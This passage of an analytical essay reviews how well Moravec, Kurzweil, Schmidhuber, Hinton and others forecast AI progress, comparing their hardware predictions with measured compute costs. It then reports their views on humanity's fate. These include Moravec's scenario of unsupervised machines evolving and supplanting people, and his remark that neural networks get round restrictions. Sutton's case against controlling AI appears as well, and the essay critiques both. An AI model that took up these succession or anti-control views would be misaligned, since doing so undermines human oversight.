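Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19 in one published version of the analysis and 0.21 in the other. Multiplying every wait they forecast by 1.5 gave a score of 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 gave 0.26 or 0.29, depending on the version. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

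The score overstates their skill, however. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance would have scored about 0.215. The researchers predicted roughly how many milestones AI would reach, but their knowledge of which ones would come first added little. Levermore's method rounded their probabilities in ways that probably worsened their score somewhat, and he rightly notes that randomly swapping the forecasts between milestones gave a worse score, 0.31. But random swapping attaches confident forecasts to the wrong events, so it is easier to beat than giving every milestone the same cautious forecast.

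The 2022 round was much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than its respondents expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. They expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but one already existed in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that people choose a length of time that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten years for a fairly hard problem. That habit worked in 2016 because the fairly hard problems were about six years away.

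Good scores on short-range forecasts are therefore weak evidence about the forecast for 2061. Levermore doubted that accuracy over five years carries over to forty, and nobody could yet check the long-range forecasts. Some have since proved decades too late. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. AI systems had done both by the end of 2026.

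### Who foresaw the pace

Hinton predicted the date of human-level AI no better than his colleagues did. In 2015 he forecast 2070 at the earliest, nine years later than the median answer in the 2016 survey. Bengio's old estimate of decades or centuries was much like everyone else's. Both foresaw the method, and Hinton had foreseen by 2012 that better hardware would improve it, but the speed of the improvement surprised them as much as it did the rest of the field.

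Of the four, Schmidhuber has the best claim to have foreseen the pace of progress. Only he had steadily followed the price of computing, and he least needed to revise his dates when ChatGPT appeared. In 2006 he expected machines to outdo most people in many commercial domains by 2031, and in 2015 he said that larger networks might soon make many language tasks trivial. His claim has weaknesses, however. The 2006 forecast still has five years to run, and he did not consider it original because he believed many experts would agree with it. The 2015 prediction gave no date beyond "soon", and he attributed much of the coming progress to his own methods.

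LeCun is harder to classify because he foresaw the method as early as anyone and shared the belief in scale in 2015, but language models have repeatedly done what he said they could not. In 2024 he estimated about a decade, still much earlier than the field's median of 2047.

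## How the hardware forecasts turned out by 2026

Among the people who expected AI to advance with computing power, Moravec and Kurzweil made the forecasts that are easiest to check. Each estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much of it would match a brain, and when machines would have human abilities. The first two estimates can now be compared with measurements, and the dates for the third are close enough to judge progress towards them.

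A small error in the rate of improvement becomes a large error in the date. In 1998 Moravec put the power available to an AI program at 500 MIPS and the brain's at 100 million MIPS:

log₂ (100,000,000 ÷ 500) = log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 doublings

The gap closes in about 2016 if speed doubles every year, in 2024 if it doubles every eighteen months, and in 2033 if it doubles every two years, so the choice of rate alone moves the date by seventeen years.

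### How fast computing got cheaper

Personal computer speed did not keep doubling every year as it had in the late 1990s. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, quotes Moravec as writing that personal computers in 2008 roughly matched a 0.1-gram brain. If a 1,500-gram brain needs 100 million MIPS, a 0.1-gram brain needs about 6,700. Personal computers had a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so their speed had doubled about six times in eleven years, or once every twenty-two months. Yearly doubling would have taken them past 200,000 MIPS.

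According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by 2009 Moravec expected the gap to take another 20 to 30 years to close, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for such a slowdown, but Moravec's own figures for personal computers show one after 1997.

A major cause was the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor lets engineers reduce its voltage and current in the same proportion. The smaller transistor switches faster and uses less power, so a chip can hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. Manufacturers relied on this for thirty years to make processors faster. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors had begun to leak current even when switched off. Transistors kept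 shrinking, but running them much faster would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which speeds up only programs that can divide up their work.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec mentioned heat as one of the industry's worries but expected engineers to overcome it as they had overcome earlier problems. He thought they could stretch existing techniques for another decade, to chips with over 100,000 MIPS, and that components based on quantum interference would then start to take over. Those components never reached mass-produced processors.

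Epoch AI's estimate that graphics processors had a doubling time of about two and a half years is based on 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was shorter, at 2.07 years, for the chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and longer, at 2.95 years, for the best-value chip of each month. For AI chips since 2023, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3.

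The unit matters as well. In a 2008 study that Epoch AI cites, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar had doubled every 1.7 years, but floating-point operations per dollar only every 2.3. Applied to Moravec's gap of 17.6 doublings, the various rates give these dates:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moravec, late 1990s | 2016 |
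| 1.5 years | Moravec, 1980s | 2024 |
| 1.7 years | Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | 2028 |
| 2 years | Moravec, 1950s to 1970s | 2033 |
| 2.3 years | Sandberg and Bostrom, floating-point operations | 2038 |
| 2.5 years | Epoch AI, graphics processors | 2041 |

The measured rate for graphics processors is the slowest in the table, but a home computer reached Moravec's target in 2025, at least on paper.

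### A graphics card and a brain

The GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, has 21,760 small processors that run at about 2.4 billion cycles a second. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

21,760 × 2 × 2.4 billion ≈ 10^14 operations per second

This is almost exactly Moravec's figure for the brain. The card's list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, though many buyers paid more and also needed a computer to put it in. Data-centre chips offered similar performance for the money. At the end of 2025 a dollar spent on them bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure Epoch AI gets by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. $1,000 therefore bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

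Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10^14 operations per second in 2025 is one doubling every eighteen months, but the growth was uneven. If a 500-MIPS machine cost $1,000 in 1998, a dollar bought half a million instructions per second. In 2006, a dollar spent on Nvidia's $599 GeForce 8800 GTX gaming card bought about 580 million floating-point operations per second, more than a thousand times as many. After that, the cards improved at roughly Epoch AI's slower rate. Most of the leap came from moving the work from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which Nvidia opened to ordinary programmers with its CUDA software in 2007. The shift to graphics chips probably also helps explain why Kurzweil's graph, which follows the best value available in each period, shows a doubling every sixteen months from 2005 to 2023.

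Part of the leap is only a change of unit, from instructions to floating-point operations. Instructions include fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers and jumping to another part of the program, whereas floating-point operations are only arithmetic. A 1990s MIPS rating gives a rough idea of how fast one processor runs an ordinary program. A graphics card's peak rating assumes that thousands of processors are multiplying and adding at once and never wait for data. A program in which each step depends on the last would use a tiny fraction of the card's peak speed.

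In his 1998 chapter, Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only a thousand for anything else. He guessed that a general-purpose machine might need ten times the resources of a specialised one for the same job. A graphics card is somewhere in between, since it can run many programs but only some of them fast. It suits his benchmark task, detecting edges in an image, because that task applies the same small calculation to every pixel. The comparison with 10^14 is therefore fairer for vision than for step-by-step reasoning.

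The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of the 100 million megabytes Moravec estimated for the brain. No home computer sold in 2026 comes close to his estimate, and the best AI systems run on many chips in data centres partly because they do not fit on one.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019, enough to match his estimate of the brain. The RTX 2080 Ti, Nvidia's best mainstream gaming card in 2019, had a list price of about $1,000 and a peak of about 1.3 × 10^13, roughly 1,500 times less than he forecast. The RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of 200. If performance doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, a home computer will reach his figure between 2038 and 2044. The RTX 5090 already meets the lower estimate of 10^14 that follows from his 2012 book.

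### Spending on training

A home computer was the wrong machine to watch. Companies built the AI systems of the 2020s with enormous training runs, and the cost of a run grew much faster than hardware got cheaper. Epoch AI estimates the cost of each run by spreading the price of the computers over the time the run used them:

| Model | Year | Operations in training | Cost in 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
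| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, training compute rose about 1,600-fold and the cost rose 250-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of six or seven. The increase in compute took five years, but on a constant budget of $2 million it would have taken more than 25 at the measured rate of improvement in graphics processors' computing per dollar.

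Estimates of the growth in training costs depend on the period and the models they include. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's current dashboard gives 3.5-fold a year, and the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is about 2.9-fold a year. The cost of a single training run also leaves out experiments and the computers that serve customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

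Moravec did consider training. The factory computer he imagined, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, could have performed about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Training Grok 4 would have taken the same computer about 160 years. Moravec did not anticipate how much developers would spend. The richest researchers in his 1998 funding model each had $10 million a year for computers, and he doubted that anyone would pay even that much. The Grok 4 training run cost fifty times that amount.

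### What better software added

Neither man measured software progress, and researchers still find it hard to do. The usual method is to measure how much less compute a newer system needs to match an older one. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better algorithms contributed roughly half as much to the performance of leading models as increases in compute did. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running models of a given ability. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it estimated a software gain of about threefold a year.

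In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho reviewed the evidence on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. His best guess is tenfold a year, but he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. He distrusts his own number because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 was a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a broadly similar design from almost six years earlier. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data.

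Another explanation, which matters more for judging Moravec, is that some of the best ideas of recent years may have been of little use until people had the compute for them. This is close to Moravec's 1976 argument that more power would lead people to better designs. Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match the LSTM's results at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the advantage is more than 20,000-fold, although nobody ran the experiment anywhere near that scale. If the pattern holds, a forecaster cannot simply add up the gains from hardware and software, because part of the software gain depends on the hardware.

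### Shulman's assessment in 2021

Carl Shulman, who had worked on AI risk for more than a decade, wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue that Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He wrote that Moravec and Kurzweil, like the computer industry, had not foreseen the end of Dennard scaling or the slower fall in the price of computing, and that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts. But he saw "a very compute-intensive AI boom in the right region of compute space".

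A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second does about 10^23 in thirty years. The largest language model of 2021 on Epoch AI's list took 2.0 × 10^24 operations to train, about twenty times as many. Shulman noted that Moravec had expected training to need far more than one lifetime of brain computation.

Shulman argued more broadly that forecasters should pay most attention to compute, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few orders. He conceded that researchers and time matter too. Another commenter objected that no amount of hardware could make ELIZA compete with GPT-3. The best reply in the thread was that new algorithms mainly extend the range over which more compute keeps helping, so hardware can reasonably be credited with much of the gain even though the algorithm made it possible. Ho's comparison of the transformer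 and the LSTM supports this.

Another objection was that hardware had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without producing human-level AI. Gwern replied that Moravec considered compute only a prerequisite, and that research could properly start once it was cheap.

Since 2021 the hardware slowdown has eased, and the price-performance of AI chips is now improving faster than Epoch AI's long-run rate. Training runs have grown from about 20 times the computation in a human lifetime, by Moravec's estimate, to about 5,000 times. Shulman had written that the rapid growth of investment was a reason to expect human-level AI within the next decade or so, and companies have kept increasing their investment. The criticism that AI's abilities lagged Moravec's forecasts now holds up least well, because AI is no longer clearly behind them in reasoning, although it is still behind in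 robotics.

### Ability in late 2026

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly floods. Arithmetic and memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within half a century.

Computers can now do most of the tasks that Moravec placed in the foothills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a program can work out unfamiliar environments for itself, and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Moravec had the order partly wrong. He placed conversation near the top, with social interaction, but computers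 matched people at it before they matched an ordinary person's hand-eye coordination. Conversation probably came first because people have written down far more about how they talk than about how they move.

Kurzweil's definition of human-level AI, the ability to do any cognitive task an educated person can, is harder to meet than an exam. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it tested, including two newer ones, met the standard for an employee. This is one small organisation's work, but it is the kind of work Kurzweil's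 forecast is about.

People who use the same AI systems disagree about whether those systems are already artificial general intelligence (AGI). Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI has arrived. Mollick (2026), who teaches at the Wharton business school, defined AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, with important weaknesses inside many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

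Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in this length at about tenfold a year now, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expects the pace to slow but still gives a median estimate of about three years until artificial general intelligence.

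The shortest timelines come from the AI risk community. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. A forecast that changes this quickly deserves some caution, since it could be too early or too late. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues for a slower path. He thinks the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

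| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | artificial general intelligence | median of about three years |
| Metaculus forecasters | AI passes a long Turing test with hostile judges | median April 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 onwards | human-level AI | by 2029 |
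| Sutton, 2015 and 2025 | human-level AI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Moravec, 1988 | robots that far outreason people and match their movement | about 2038 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | median 2047 |

The definitions differ too much to rank the dates exactly, but Kurzweil's date is now in the middle of the range. In 1999 it was far earlier than almost anyone else's. If Lifland and colleagues are right, his date is a little late.

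### Errors that cancelled

Kurzweil's date looks good partly because his mistakes offset one another. He expected a $1,000 home computer to match the brain's computing power around 2020, and the software to take about nine more years. Correcting only his forecast of computing prices moves that computer to between 2038 and 2044, and human-level AI to around 2050. Two things he did not allow for moved the date earlier. Companies paid for training runs thousands of times larger than a home computer could manage, so they did not have to wait for his $1,000 machine. They also got the software by training networks on text, which was quicker than waiting for neuroscientists to work out how the brain does it.

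Moravec's hardware date has a similar history. He extended a rate of improvement that ordinary processors could not sustain, and the move to graphics chips made up the difference. He expected robots to match people only around 2038, which also left more time for things other than hardware to go wrong. He may prove to have forecast reasoning a decade too late and movement too early.

The cancellation was only partly luck, because cheap computing helped cause the spending that made up for slower hardware progress. Hinton's students trained AlexNet on two graphics processors in 2012, and the result persuaded companies to pay for larger networks. Each success made a bigger budget easier to justify. But Moravec didn't predict that investors would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training run, and he couldn't have worked out from his price curve when they would start.

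## What the forecasters said about danger, and what risk thinkers took from them

Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton each wrote about what would happen to humanity after machines matched it. Moravec expected machines to replace people and welcomed this. Kurzweil expected people to merge with AI. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity in some form and thinks people should prepare for this without fear. None of them was warning of a catastrophe, but someone who read Moravec's predictions without his opinion of them could easily take him for a risk thinker. Several people read Moravec or Kurzweil before becoming risk thinkers.

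### Moravec's children

In *Mind Children* Moravec argued that people inherit both genes and culture, and that culture will no longer need human bodies to carry it once robots can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. He called this a genetic takeover. organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* includes his forecast of a world in which humanity "has been swept away by the tide of cultural change". He denied that this would be oblivion. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argued that culture already makes up by far the larger part of us, measured as information, and that intelligent machines would carry it on as "the children of our minds".

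The 1991 essay describes a gentle transition. Machines run the companies, do the research and move production into space, leaving the Earth as a nature preserve that the machines subsidise. Anyone who doesn't want to be left behind can have a robot surgeon copy their brain into a computer, layer by layer, and then think ten thousand times faster.

Four years later Moravec no longer expected the preserve to last. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of him for Wired, describes what he expected instead. By about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, who would live on a tax on automated companies. Laws built into the machines would keep the companies honest, and other companies would suppress any that went rogue. Then a company with a research station in space would go bankrupt, leaving its machines unsupervised. They would compete, evolve and spread towards the Earth. "I don't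 think humanity will last long under these conditions", Moravec said, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless". He considered his projection at least 50% probable, well above Hinton's recent estimate of the risk of extinction, though Moravec set no deadline for the last stage.

Moravec's 1998 paper, which compared computing power to a rising flood, advised people to "build Arks as that day nears", which seems to mean joining the machines. *Robot* extended his forecast to the end of the universe, with everything turning into an expanding sphere of computation. Huxiu reports that he also allowed for an Oedipal ending, in which robots return from space and destroy what remains of their biological ancestors. This prospect did not trouble him much, though he did not look forward to it.

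Moravec gave Platt several reasons for his optimism. He said the robots would not mean our extinction, just as a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of its parents. They would be interested in their origins and could re-create human society in simulation. He also argued that some disaster, such as a large comet or a change in the sun, would eventually wipe out biological humans anyway.

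Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, told Platt that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review of the book, the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific". According to Huxiu, Weizenbaum also debated Moravec in Germany and said that Moravec was in effect proposing genocide. Moravec remembers thinking that no species lasts for ever. That is true but a poor answer, since the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify murder.

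The comparison with children is also weak because it assumes that robots will share much of our outlook, as children usually share their parents'. Moravec expected this because people would write the robots' motives. He admitted to Platt that the arrangement "is unstable" and that everything would depend on how people made the machines. He thought that writing their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did, which is very close to what AI safety researchers now say about their own work. In 2026 he told his interviewer that neural networks do not allow such control because they grow instead of being written, and that the ways they get round restrictions already show it will not work very well. He concluded that people will have to make way for them regardless. He no longer assumes that people can give the machines their motives, which was what made them our heirs, but he still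 accepts that they will succeed us.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil is known as an optimist, but *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on the dangers of engineered diseases, self-replicating microscopic machines and hostile AI. He thought AI would help to defend against the first two, but conceded that nothing could give absolute protection against an AI more intelligent than its opponents. He hoped that many different groups would develop AI, that people would use it everywhere, and that it would gradually enter their bodies and brains. He thought it would then reflect human values because it would be part of humanity.

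He still believes this. A 2024 TIME profile reports his view that people have not encountered any risk that would "doom humanity", and that the benefits of technology far outweigh its dangers. His example is a drone, which can carry medicine or a bomb. He expects brain-to-computer interfaces to make people "much smarter", and says nobody would want to go back to the intelligence of a lesser animal.

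Drones are a good example of a technology that people can misuse, but they have no plans of their own. Humanity's survival so far is little comfort, because nobody has lived alongside machines that are more capable than people in every respect. Weighing benefits against harms also works best when a society can survive and correct its mistakes.

A harder problem with the merger is timing. Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045, so for up to sixteen years machines may surpass people who have not yet caught up. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, began human trials in January 2024. Its implants let paralysed people control a computer, but they don't make anyone more intelligent. Even a completed merger might not preserve much that is human. Kurzweil expects the computers of the mid-2040s to have far more computing power than all human brains combined, so a merged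 mind would be almost entirely machine. Whether it kept human values would depend on the machine part, so Kurzweil's solution works only if someone has already made AI safe.

Weizenbaum criticised Kurzweil too. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list for scholars, recalls the 2010 documentary *Plug & Pray*, which contrasts the two men and shows Weizenbaum warning that his colleagues have been seduced by their own inventions. The warning is a weak argument about AI, since an infatuated inventor can still be right. It is a better reason to check Kurzweil's optimism about the merger separately from his record on computing.

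### Sutton's succession

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that AI will succeed humanity:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable, and that it could turn out well or badly. Patel agreed with all four steps. Most risk thinkers would too, since the same steps make up much of the case for worrying about AI.

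Sutton then divides the history of the universe into four stages, which produced stars, planets, life and now designed beings, and says humanity should be proud of bringing about the fourth. He thinks people will understand designed minds and be able to improve them deliberately, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. Turing Post quotes him as saying that having AIs as successors "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

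He also objects to attempts to control AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a 2023 discussion in which he called it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In the abstract of one of his talks, Sutton contrasts "centralized control based on fear/safety" with decentralised cooperation and writes that the politics of AI resembles the politics of people. He blamed public fear of AI partly on its politicisation in a September 2025 speech, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

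Patel's best objection was that kinship settles very little. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He added that someone who wanted change in pre-revolutionary Russia should have asked what kind of change. Sutton replied that this depends on how good one thinks the present is, and that he is open to change because he thinks it is "pretty bad". He also thought it aggressive to insist that the whole future follow one's own wishes, and recommended working towards local goals such as the welfare of one's family.

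This does not answer Patel, because a parent who cares only about his own family still has a reason to ask whether the coming machines will leave it alone. Sutton agreed that people might teach AI general principles, as they teach children, and added that any change should be voluntary. But in his fourth step he claims that intelligent things gain power whether or not anyone consents. If he is right, a person who does not want a successor will get one anyway, so Sutton needs a reason to expect the powerful party to respect the refusal. The closest he comes to giving one is his hope for decentralised cooperation. People have often cooperated with stronger neighbours, but usually when the stronger side needed something from them.

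### Facts, values and what to do

These men disagree with risk thinkers about different things:

| | What happens to people | Is it bad? | Can people steer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | machines replace them | no, the machines are their descendants | in 1995, partly; in 2026, hardly |
| Kurzweil | they merge with AI and benefit | no | yes, with safeguards and wide use |
| Sutton | AI or augmented people succeed them, with good or bad results | not necessarily | a little, and central control would be a mistake |
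| Yudkowsky today | superintelligent AI kills them | yes | only by not building it |

Moravec and Yudkowsky both expect machines to displace humanity, and they differ mainly about whether that would be a loss. More data about chips or language models would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about whether a world full of thinking machines would be worth as much as one with people in it, and whether a person's wish to go on living should count against such a world. Moravec's idea of resurrection is a partial exception, since it relies on a prediction that machines will want to re-create people.

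Kurzweil disagrees with risk thinkers about what will happen. If implants fail to keep people level with AI, or if capable AI resists the people it is supposed to join, his forecast is wrong by his own standards. Sutton is harder to place because he accepts that people will lose their dominant position but does not say whether they will survive. His quarrel with risk thinkers is largely about whether trying to control AI makes things better or worse.

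Moravec's attitude still has followers. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He thought they were lucky to have been born at a time when they could upload their minds instead. Moravec said in a 2026 interview that he no longer wants to be uploaded, because it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

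### Joy reads Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecast immediately alarmed at least one prominent reader, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, received an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and published his reaction in Wired in April 2000 as *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He knew such ideas from science fiction, but Kurzweil was an engineer he respected, and Kurzweil treated them as near-term prospects. Joy found plausible a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that they could not safely switch them off. He then learned that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy later read Moravec's *Robot*, which warns that species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors.

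Joy's argument also depended on compute. He had assumed that chips would stop improving at the usual rate by about 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that this rate might continue until about 2030. Computers would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which works out to one doubling every eighteen months. He thought this much power, combined with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, would let small groups build things that copy themselves and spread out of control. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research.

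Kurzweil answered that a broad ban would need a totalitarian government to enforce it, would deprive people of the benefits, and would drive the work underground, where less responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild. The two men drew opposite conclusions from almost the same forecast, so the forecast alone cannot explain either man's conclusion.

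### Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had connected hardware forecasts with danger before Joy did. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that Moravec later hosted on his website, Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, relying largely on the hardware trend, and he named human extinction as one possible result. He wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers matched the brain. He thought self-aware machines would come only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain, because the software would take many false starts. He cited Moravec's estimate that hardware would reach the brain's level in ten to forty years, which he said most participants at a 1992 workshop had accepted. Vinge was a risk thinker by the definition used here, and his date rested partly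 on Moravec's work.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made his own forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997). He took Moravec's retina-based figure of 10^14 operations per second as his low estimate of the brain's compute. For the high one he counted parts, as Kurzweil did:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 connections × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations per second

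Bostrom rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, down to 10^17 for his high figure. He calculated that the fastest computers would reach the low figure, 10^14, between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were accurate, as IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005 and Summit, another IBM supercomputer, passed 10^17 in 2018. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could well arrive in the first third of the century. The paper is mostly about dates, and his reputation as a risk thinker came from other work. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the main threats to humanity's existence.

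Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which borrows Vinge's term and begins with the hardware trend. Computing speed doubles every two years, he reasoned, because people do two years of work on it. If computers as capable as people take over that work, the first doubling takes two years, the next one takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and so on:

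2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By Yudkowsky's calculation, computing speed would become infinite within four years of human-level AI. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but the calculation shows how he got from Moore's law to an abrupt event. Neither Moravec's curve nor Kurzweil's included anything so sudden. At the time, Yudkowsky welcomed the prospect and wanted to hasten it. By 2001 he was writing about how to make such an AI friendly to people.

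Huxiu adds that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson used early mailing lists in the 1990s to discuss questions Moravec had raised, including whether an AI could improve itself repeatedly and how fast. Kurzweil's graphs also owed much to Moravec, and Huxiu traces the expectation from this circle to Silicon Valley, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Gwern, who has written a lot about AI risk, at first thought Moravec's reasoning seemed like numerology but was later persuaded by it.

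### Kurzweil's readers in the laboratories

TIME reports that Kurzweil's books inspired Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, now a leading researcher at Anthropic, to dedicate their careers to AI. Both worry about its dangers. Legg said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and Leike has spent most of his career trying to make AI systems do what people intend.

Legg is the clearest case because he has described how he got his date. He told Patel in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 and been persuaded that compute and data would grow exponentially for decades. From this he estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, one year before Kurzweil's date, and he was still giving that estimate in 2023. Legg has one of the best long-range forecasting records of any risk thinker, and much of his reasoning came from a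 forecaster outside the risk community.

Legg took his forecast from Kurzweil, so the two cannot count as separate successes. Legg deserves credit for choosing well, since most computer scientists who knew of Kurzweil's date did not believe it, but choosing a good forecast is easier than making one.

The dependence is only partial, and it varies from person to person. Bostrom gave Moravec's figure alongside one a thousand times higher. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil could all see Moore's law for themselves, so some of their agreement comes from that trend rather than from one another. Yudkowsky has since rejected the hardware method altogether, as his 2021 dialogue shows, but others kept it. Carlsmith's report, which included a retina-based estimate among its methods, was the starting point for Cotra's Bio Anchors.

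Risk thinkers also took much more from the forecasters about the pace of progress than about the danger. Moravec's curve gives a date for brain-equivalent compute but implies nothing about what a machine with that much compute would want. Yudkowsky drew on an older idea for that. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

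## Whether outside foresight undercuts the claim

How much the outside forecasters' record weakens the uniqueness claim depends on which version of the claim is meant. The exclusive version says that only risk thinkers foresaw rapid progress. The comparative version says that they foresaw it more often than other people did, and the evidential version says that their foresight is a reason to trust them about danger.

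### One counterexample

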